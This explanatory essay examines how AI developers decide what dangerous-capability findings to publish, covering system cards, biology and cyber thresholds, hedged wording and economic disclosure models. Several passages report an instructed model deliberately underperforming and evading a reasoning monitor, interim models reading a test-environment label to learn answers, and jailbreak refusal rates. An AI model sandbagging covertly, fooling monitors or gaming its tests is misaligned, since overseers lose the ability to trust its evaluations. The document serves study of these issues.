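# Why AI developers publish or withhold dangerous-capability findings

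## Dangerous-capability findings and the people who read them

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test whether their models can do things that could help someone cause deaths or damage on a large scale, such as give useful help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. A dangerous-capability finding is the result of such a test together with the developer's judgement of what it means. Developers publish many of their findings in a system card (some call it a model card), a document that comes out with a new model and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers largely decide how much of a finding to include in the card, and its readers include lawyers, investors, rivals and government officials.

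Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Knowing the history of smallpox doesn't meet this definition because it removes no obstacle for an attacker, but being able to work out why a virus culture keeps failing might. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill of this sort is one of the main bottlenecks for novices.

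### Tests and thresholds

Developers try to decide in advance which levels of ability would matter. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names these levels, called capability thresholds, and commits to stronger safeguards at each one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of the policies. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold therefore changes what the developer may do next and takes time and money to act on, even if nobody outside the company hears of it.

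Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model the company offers only to vetted customers, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

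Anthropic gave the model virology questions with images, and it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Specialists then worked through attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Anthropic decided to treat the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not reached CB-2.

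An uplift trial is a more direct test because it compares people who have the model with people who do not. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic ran one in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

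Cyber tests are easier to score because a break-in either works or does not. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, but cautions that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

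A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. Success on a simulated network is good evidence that a model meets this threshold, but someone still has to judge how far the result applies to real systems.

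### From test to publication

Suppose a developer's testers come to believe that its model gives novices substantial help with one stage of making a known biological weapon. The developer has several decisions to make before it publishes anything about this. OpenAI left an unusually full record of such decisions when it found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

A developer has to decide whether to test at all. Anthropic says that it may skip laborious methods such as uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier, because the result would probably not change its risk assessment. This is reasonable, but it requires guessing the result without running the test. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed one uplift trial across seven developers, and it was Anthropic's. Without a comparison group, a developer can say that its model can provide a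 great deal of information about a given step, but it has much weaker grounds for saying that the model helps novices with that step.

Results also depend on how much effort testers put into what developers call elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and extra training to draw an ability out. OpenAI describes its results as a "lower bound", since longer runs or better tools might reveal more. A model with safety training will decline some dangerous questions that it could have answered, so testers either use a version without that training or correct the score. The correction can determine whether the score reaches a threshold. On 60 questions about practical know-how in biology, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score was 90%.

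Scores can also be too high. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

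A developer can describe the same finding with different degrees of confidence. In the summary of its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Some pages later, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and after the automated results it concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Each wording is a defensible account of the same evidence, and people who quote the card can choose whichever they prefer.

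The scores do not determine the wording either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on system cards, agreed with Anthropic that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what higher number would have triggered the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* makes the related complaint that much of the judgement about Mythos 5.1 may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. Two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. A panel like that would disagree over the word "substantial" in the invented sentence.

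Before publication, a finding has a smaller audience. OpenAI acted immediately on its provisional conclusion about Astra, pausing internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also said it would bring in government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Outside testers also learn the result and may publish their own, as the security company Irregular did. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones in one suite of real-world targets, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" category. A reader who sees only Astra's 100% on ExploitBench will form a rather different picture.

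The system card includes only a selection of this material. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent cards and found that all of them gave little detail on several items, including examples of the test material and the elicitation conditions. Without those conditions, a reader cannot tell whether a model scored low because it lacks the capability or because the testers did too little to elicit it. Developers may also redact passages, as Anthropic did in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of all the company's models together.

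The last decision is when to publish. OpenAI concluded on the evening of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day, almost four weeks before release, and gave transparency as its reason. On September 1 it changed its finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets". It published the system card on September 3 and kept correcting and extending it through the month. Anthropic usually publishes a system card with each release and its risk reports on a separate schedule. A developer that publishes only at release can hold back a finding about an unreleased model for as long as it delays the release, without breaking a promise.

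### Four groups of readers

People inside the company consider every word of a sentence like "The model gives novices substantial help with step X" before it appears in a system card. Readers see the sentence without knowing about those deliberations, and they want different things from it.

In court, a dangerous-capability finding could be used as evidence of what the developer knew. If someone later uses the model in an attack, the victims' lawyers will compare the date of the finding with the release date and ask what the company did in between.

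Investors read a dangerous-capability finding to estimate what it may cost the company through lawsuits, a late launch, or features it has to switch off. If the company is selling shares to the public, they will also compare the finding with what the company told them about its risks.

A drug company considering buying access learns from a dangerous-capability finding that the model is good at biology and that the developer will probably block some of what the company's chemists want to do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but that it is not yet usable for professional biology research because requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design go to another model. Competitors learn from such findings how far ahead or behind they are.

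Officials and the public read a dangerous-capability finding as a warning, and perhaps as a reason to make rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

### Capability, safety and policy

All of these readers are likely to read too much into the sentence. It describes what the model can do, which testers often measure with the safeguards off. Most customers get the model with the safeguards on, so the sentence doesn't mean that the product is unsafe. The AI Security Institute states that its results do not reflect performance in public deployment. In one announcement, OpenAI said both that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release.

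The distinction depends on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers and account monitoring have to catch what the model lets through, and outsiders must rely on OpenAI for much of the evidence that they do. It is therefore not foolish to infer danger from the capability, but the inference also assumes that the safeguards will fail, which the sentence about step X does not establish.

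Readers also can't infer from strong safeguards that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic restricts access to dual-use biology research on Mythos 5.1 even though it judges that the model falls short of CB-2. It did the same with the earlier Mythos 5, and *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* concludes that developers make many of their real decisions in an ambiguous range below the official thresholds.

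Accepting a finding does not commit a reader to a particular policy. In its August note, OpenAI listed the steps it was taking and asked for no new law. Of two people who accept the finding in full, one could want the government to license such models and the other could want defenders to have them as soon as possible.

### Withholding

A developer that expects readers to confuse these things has a motive to publish less. Withholding covers any choice that keeps a finding from outsiders, including not testing, not writing the result down, delaying publication, summarising without figures, and redacting. What leads developers to withhold findings, and how could anyone tell?

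A developer may leave a detail out of a model card because of fear of a lawsuit, a share offering, a rival, or a fight over regulation. But a biosecurity specialist would also remove the name of a step simply because it might help an attacker, and readers can't tell from the card which reason applied. Complete silence about a risk is even harder to interpret. When the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about one model each, it listed cyber risks as "Not Mentioned" for three of them. That entry could mean that nobody ran a test or that the developer withheld the result. To tell which, an outsider needs evidence that the developer did not select, such as an independent tester's results or internal documents that surface in a lawsuit.

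## What developers publish, leave out and hedge

An omission from one developer's system card is easier to interpret when another developer has published the same kind of information. If two companies publish their models' virology scores next to those of human experts, a third company that publishes neither can't easily argue that such figures are impossible to publish. The comparison leaves fewer explanations for the omission, though it doesn't reveal the third company's motive.

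### Five developers' cards

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most detail. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory know-how to check it against the High threshold in biology. For each test, OpenAI published the raw score, a second score that counts refusals as correct answers, and an "indicative threshold" derived from human experts.

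| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's raw score | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI suspects the last two tests in the table are saturated, meaning they can no longer distinguish between strong models, and is considering dropping them. Without them, Astra would pass one of the two remaining thresholds.

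The Critical threshold in biology concerns help for experts who want to develop something new and highly dangerous. OpenAI ran four biological prediction tests for it, three of them new, and Astra scored below the indicative threshold on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60 on predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein. These indicative thresholds are not based on human scores. OpenAI chose those for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them is difficult. Readers can see how far Astra fell below each threshold, but they have little basis for judging whether it was set at the right level.

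OpenAI also published results that reflect poorly on its own tests. Astra scored 0% on an older protein-binding test, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI disclosed that some interim versions of Astra had used a label in the test environment to work out how many answers were correct, and it is retiring the test.

Anthropic relies more on exercises with people. For Mythos 5.1, it paired biologists with AI specialists and gave each team 16 hours with the model to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Two of the five teams had a plant-disease specialist, and the other three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. It published this result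 even though it weighs against the company's judgement that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold, which is the ability to stand in for rare specialists. Anthropic defends that judgement with other evidence, including the model's order-of-magnitude errors and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors.

The next version came out on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a similar exercise from that version's card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

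The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of eight developers also recorded how each had tested its model and classified the result. The biology section took up twelve pages of the card for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, five for OpenAI's GPT-5, three for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for Grok 4 from xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit.

The contents differed as well as the length. Google DeepMind covered nuclear and radiological weapons, which the institute did not list for the others' test programmes, and disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for cyber uplift without reaching the threshold. xAI gave benchmark scores for biology, chemistry and hacking but no classification, so readers had no judgement of what the scores meant. Meta wrote that experts had designed tests of whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with such weapons, but it gave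 no scope, method or classification for the tests.

The table compares the institute's descriptions of these three 2025 models with the 2026 cards of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a better guide to the range of practice than to what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publish for their current models.

| Developer and model | Dangers covered | Scores and human comparison | Results without safeguards | Timing of the card |
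|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber, autonomy, manipulation | Scores for most tests, human comparison for some | Yes | With the release |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement | Scores, with human comparison for the High tests in biology | Yes | Same day |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyber, AI research, deceptive behaviour | Scores; reviewers disagree about human comparison in biology | None listed | About three weeks after the first release |
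| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Weapons, cyber | None listed | None listed | With the release |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Biology, chemistry, cyber, deception and manipulation | Scores, no human comparison listed | None listed | About six weeks after release |

This kind of list records whether a developer addressed a subject. It does not distinguish a good test from a poor one, and it depends on the developer's own description of what it did.

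Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has a much broader scope. It scores companies out of 100 on matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release. In the 2025 edition, the average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The compilers also changed the indicators and added companies, which may explain part of the fall. The index is a poor guide to dangerous-capability findings, since a company can gain many points for describing its data without disclosing anything about bioweapons.

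### Results before and after safeguards

In early 2025 the research nonprofit FAR.AI argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test their models both with and without safeguards and publish both sets of results. If a model looks safe only because it is weak, nobody learns whether its safeguards would hold in a stronger successor. If it looks safe because it refuses dangerous requests, nobody learns how much harm it could do if someone got around the refusals or stole the model.

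FAR.AI looked at seven systems and found that OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and had left out results with safeguards. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta had written one vague sentence about finding no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1.

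To show what a reader misses, FAR.AI tested four models. It measured their knowledge with a public set of chemistry questions, then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70 to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally risky. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards and chose its cut-offs for illustration, so the test demonstrates the method but doesn't establish how dangerous either model was.

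OpenAI and Anthropic now report tests of their models both with and without safeguards. Anthropic notes throughout its 2026 card whether it tested Mythos 5.1, which it uses to measure underlying capabilities, or Fable 5.1, the same model with the safeguards that ordinary customers get. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, one without refusal training, for most of the biology tests at the Critical level. It ran its published jailbreak tests with the classifiers that screen customers' requests turned off, so the scores measure only the model's own refusals and understate the protection in place when customers use Astra.

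Methods still differ between companies, which makes their figures hard to compare. On the virology test, on which human experts score 22%, OpenAI reports 63% for Astra, counting refusals as correct. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, left out the questions it refused, and got 57.8%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1 on an updated version of the test, and it took several of its scores in this area from an earlier snapshot with the safety training removed. A journalist could use these numbers to rank either company's model higher, depending mostly on how each tester treated refusals.

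### Whether the scores support the conclusions

In mid-2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explained why the developer considered its models' scores acceptable. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. But its o3 model had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests, and had done so well on the fourth that OpenAI called it nearly saturated. These results look like evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. OpenAI may have had good grounds for concluding otherwise, but it did not give them or state which score would have changed its mind.

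Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but, according to Stein-Perlman, compared none of them with human performance. Some months later, the Future of Life Institute listed human and expert baselines for the same model. Either Google had added them by then or the two reviewers counted different things.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than its predecessor in cyber tests on three simulated networks, but didn't give a result. The predecessor had already succeeded on two of the three.

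Stein-Perlman also argued that developers often get less out of a model than a determined user would. When other researchers repeated Meta's tests of one model's hacking ability with better tools and prompts, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be correct, but its tests did not support it. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman concedes that these examples are cherry-picked, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

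One commenter defended the developers' high thresholds by arguing that a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use in a laboratory, because test questions are short and self-contained while real work requires a model to remember what it has done and learn from it over weeks. This is a reasonable argument against taking an expert-level score as proof of danger. By the same reasoning, however, developers can't rely much on low scores on these tests to show that a model is safe. The commenter also couldn't see how the argument would justify treating Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and the smaller Sonnet 4 as not.

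Developers have since answered some of these complaints. OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each of its biology tests, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that the company used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". Readers can now tell which results the company relied on. Mowshowitz's question about what number would have triggered CB-2 shows that the complaint still applies to Anthropic, at least in biology.

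OpenAI's tests of Astra give a new reason to distrust low scores. OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI does not report that it deliberately underperformed on any of the real capability tests. The result still weakens every low score in the same card, and OpenAI's decision to publish it suggests that the company wanted to do more than reassure readers.

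### Late and missing cards

In 2025 several system cards came out well after the models they described, and one never came out. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2, at first only for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It rated the underlying model as Medium risk and said it would publish a system card when it widened access. FAR.AI pointed to the missing card as a gap in OpenAI's otherwise good record. OpenAI published the card on February 25.

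Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said to TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one.

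xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. The card that the Future of Life Institute links to has August 20 in its file name. Researchers at rival companies criticised the release, and Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had in fact tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That dealt with the suspicion that nobody had run the tests, but it left open why the results were missing.

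The explanations from OpenAI and Google depend on how they classified their models and releases. They said that a limited launch did not yet call for a card, that an experimental release did not count as a full one, and that a model behind the frontier did not need a card. Each of these is a possible reading of a promise to publish, and a company could offer any of them without having seen a bad result and hidden it. But people were already using the models. An "experimental" model can help an attacker as much as a finished one can, and the company that benefits from the delay also decides what to call the release.

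There is little sign that developers used the delays to bury particular findings. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did report an unwelcome one, that the model had reached the early-warning level for cyber uplift. The delays could have come from slow paperwork in a race to launch or from fear of what readers would do with the results, and both explanations fit the dates about equally well.

By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped leaving such gaps for their leading models. OpenAI published the Astra card on the day of release and dated the GPT-6.2 card November 17, the day it launched those models. Mowshowitz was already reviewing Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 two days after that model came out. Laws in California and the EU now cover such reporting, and Anthropic has a compliance framework for them, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is voluntary.

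A card that appears on time may also change later. Anthropic corrected its June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. On September 9, OpenAI revised parts of the Astra card's alignment section, removing a comparison chart it thought was confusing. On September 22, it replaced health scores that came from a faulty setup. Both companies list these changes at the front of their cards. Anyone who quotes a card should therefore note which version they read.

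### How developers word a classification

Developers have found several ways to say whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, although on paper the answer is either yes or no. They concede different things depending on which way they choose.

#### "Ruled out"

A developer that rules out a capability is not admitting any danger, but it is claiming that its tests would have found the capability if it were there. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for bioweapons, and OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that Astra "does not reach" the High threshold for self-improvement.

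Some denials contain a partial concession. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" towards a weapon. That sentence would also be true of a model that often enabled progress, or enabled it through part of a stage. OpenAI similarly said in 2025 that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its deep research model had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI never defined "sufficiently".

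Flat denials also go out of date quickly. Eleven weeks after its statement about Astra and self-improvement, OpenAI put the model's successor in the High tier, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. Anthropic, by contrast, holds that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for automated research, partly because it sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it can attribute to AI. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate is close to a doubling and its range extends well past one, so it would have supported "cannot rule out" better than a denial.

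#### "Cannot rule out"

A developer that says it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability concedes that its tests no longer provide reassurance, but not that the model has the capability. Anthropic used this wording for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it switched on stronger bioweapons safeguards. It wrote that it had not determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for those safeguards but that, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule this out.

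OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026, while it was still testing them, and paused some internal work. In both cases the developer accepted the burden of the safeguards before it had established the danger. This is the wording's main safety advantage, because a developer that had to prove the threshold was crossed before acting would have a reason to test slowly.

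#### "Treated as"

When a developer classifies a model as a precaution, readers learn which safeguards apply, but learn only indirectly about the model itself. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for the user, in July 2025 without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High capability as a precaution, so customers got the same protections as if OpenAI had been certain.

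OpenAI was still using this wording fourteen months later, for a much stronger model. It concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High" in biology, but elsewhere in the same card it wrote that Astra "reaches" the High level. Both phrases lead to the same safeguards, so OpenAI has no practical need to choose between them. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model really gives novices substantial help, which is still unresolved after fourteen months.

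Anthropic says openly that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it "may spend less time discussing" whether a model has crossed it. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it also means that the safeguards, though welcome, can gradually take the place of a finding about the model's capabilities.

#### "Meets"

In September, OpenAI said that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, acknowledging that the model has the capability the threshold describes. By then, OpenAI had unusually concrete evidence. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It had also gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

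Even this statement has qualifications. Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access", and OpenAI believes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That belief is harder to test than an exploit, because it is a judgement about attacks that have not happened yet.

#### "Inconclusive"

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, without its safeguards, could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated and used simulated people. These are fair objections, though OpenAI had similar doubts about two of its biology tests and still treated Astra as High. One company may take precautions over a result that another would call inconclusive, so readers have to look at what the developer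 did next to see how much the label matters.

#### Uncertainty or caution about liability

A company that fears a lawsuit has reason to write "cannot rule out" or "treated as" instead of "meets", since the softer phrases give an opponent less to quote, though a company that is unsure would choose the same phrases. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of a system card has to be there "in case something goes wrong". He means routine material that he skips, but the remark also fits a document that its publisher expects to defend.

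The placement of OpenAI's hedges is some evidence that they reflect real uncertainty and not just fear of liability. OpenAI is blunt about hacking, where its testers can watch an attack succeed, and guarded about biology, where it would be irresponsible to test the risk by having novices make a weapon. Real uncertainty would produce this pattern, but fear of liability alone would make OpenAI at least as guarded about hacking, because an attack with Astra could also lead to lawsuits. The wording also changed from "cannot rule out" to the legally riskier "meets" within a month, as the evidence improved.

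Anthropic's wording on Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain as careful legal editing. In the summary, which most people will quote, Anthropic writes that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" and qualifies this only with the phrase "with some uncertainty". A lawyer trying to protect the company would presumably have moved the stronger hedges from the technical pages into the summary.

Developers may also hedge out of caution about liability, particularly in biology, where uncertainty and caution about liability lead to the same wording. A hedge is more credible when the developer names the evidence that would remove it. OpenAI does this for Astra, writing that further uplift studies in a real laboratory may change its conclusion. If it runs those studies and keeps the precautionary wording whatever they find, uncertainty will no longer be a good explanation for that wording.

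## Economic models of when a firm stays silent or avoids testing

Around 1980, economists showed that, under certain conditions, a firm can't gain by hiding a bad test result, because buyers will assume the worst if it stays silent. AI developers do leave results out, so at least one of these conditions must fail for them, and each way it can fail gives a different explanation for the silence. Economists have also studied the earlier decision whether to run a test at all, which matters because no publication rule can make a firm publish a result it doesn't have.

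### Why silence should unravel

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the central result in 1981. Suppose many firms sell a product, and its quality is spread evenly across firms from 0 to 1. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. For an AI developer, quality can stand for how reassuring its dangerous-capability findings are.

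If every firm stays silent, buyers expect average quality, 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 does better by publishing. Buyers then infer that the silent firms lie between 0 and 0.5, and lower their estimate to 0.25. Now the firms between 0.25 and 0.5 want to publish, which pushes the estimate for the rest down to 0.125. The process continues until only a firm at the bottom has no reason to publish. Economists call this unraveling. It doesn't require honesty from the firms or a law. Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that it doesn't require competition either, because a monopolist faces the same suspicious buyers.

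Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result. Most of them fit AI developers badly.

| The result assumes that | Fit with AI developers |
|---|---|
| Quality has a single dimension | Poor: the same biology score can alarm an official and attract a drug company |
| Firms know their own quality fully | Partial: developers test, but a low score may reflect weak elicitation |
| Publication is free | Poor: a finding can bring lawsuits or help a rival |
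| Firms do not act strategically towards each other | Poor: a few leading developers watch each other closely |
| Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality | Doubtful: most victims of misuse would not be customers |
| Buyers all want the same thing | Poor: a security company may want hacking ability that a school does not |
| Buyers judge silent firms correctly | Partial: specialists notice a missing score, but most customers do not |
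| Everyone knows how quality varies across the market | Poor: nobody has comparable figures for all developers |

Customers' suspicion puts less pressure to disclose on AI developers than on most sellers. A buyer who suspects that a car has bad brakes will pay less for it, but a software company has little reason to pay less for an AI model that a stranger might use to make a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Regulators, courts and investors can still penalise silence, but they act more slowly than customers.

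Publishing a result that favors one firm can also damage its whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. Similarly, if an AI developer publishes a chart showing that its model gives less help with pathogens than its rivals' models, readers also learn that all the models give some help.

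Unraveling often fails in ordinary markets too. Restaurants, for example, have usually not displayed their hygiene reports until regulations required them to. The failure of unraveling among AI developers therefore does not show that they are unusually secretive.

### When publication has a cost

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if publishing costs something, firms below a certain quality stay silent. Let c be the cost and t the quality threshold. The silent firms are spread evenly between 0 and t, so buyers value each of them at t/2. A firm exactly at t is indifferent between publishing, which gets it t − c, and staying silent, which gets it t/2, so t = 2c.

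If publishing costs 0.1, the worst 20% of firms stay silent. A firm with a quality of 0.19 is nearly twice as good as buyers assume, but it would keep only 0.09 after paying to prove this, and it gets 0.10 by staying silent. If the cost is 0.5 or more, even the best firm gains nothing by publishing.

The cost of disclosure can far exceed the expense of preparing a document. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) includes the risk of litigation and adverse reactions from regulators, customers and competitors. A developer that expects a finding to cause trouble with any of these groups therefore has a disclosure cost in the economic sense, even if the finding is not especially bad.

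According to Dranove and Jin, Boyan Jovanovic's research shows that a law forcing every firm to publish is wasteful if costs are the only reason firms stay silent. This conclusion doesn't carry over well to AI developers' fear of lawsuits, because money a developer pays to a victim is a cost to the developer but doesn't waste resources the way an unnecessary audit does.

Costs also differ between firms, and outsiders can't observe them. Suppose that half of the firms can publish for free and the other half would pay 0.2, so that the average cost is still 0.1. Under the equation from Bertomeu and colleagues, buyers then value a silent firm at about 0.14. Firms that can publish for free do so above 0.14, while the others publish only above 0.34. If two firms both have a result of 0.25, the one that can publish for free does so and the one that would have to pay stays silent, even though its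 result is no worse. About 24% of firms now stay silent, up from 20% when every firm paid 0.1.

This may explain why developers publish some unflattering results, such as OpenAI's admission that it would probably fail to catch deliberate underperformance by Astra. If every developer faced the same substantial cost, only good news would be worth publishing. When Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their theory to companies' earnings forecasts, they similarly found a substantial amount of bad news, which the theory with a single fixed cost rules out.

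Bertomeu and colleagues also show that firms sometimes disclose even when disclosure is costly. If very bad outcomes are common enough, outsiders group a silent firm with the worst cases, so almost any firm will disclose despite the cost to distinguish itself. A developer would hurt itself badly by leaving out a biology section if readers took the omission to mean that its model might help someone start a pandemic. Developers that omit such sections presumably expect a milder reaction.

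### When the cost comes from a rival

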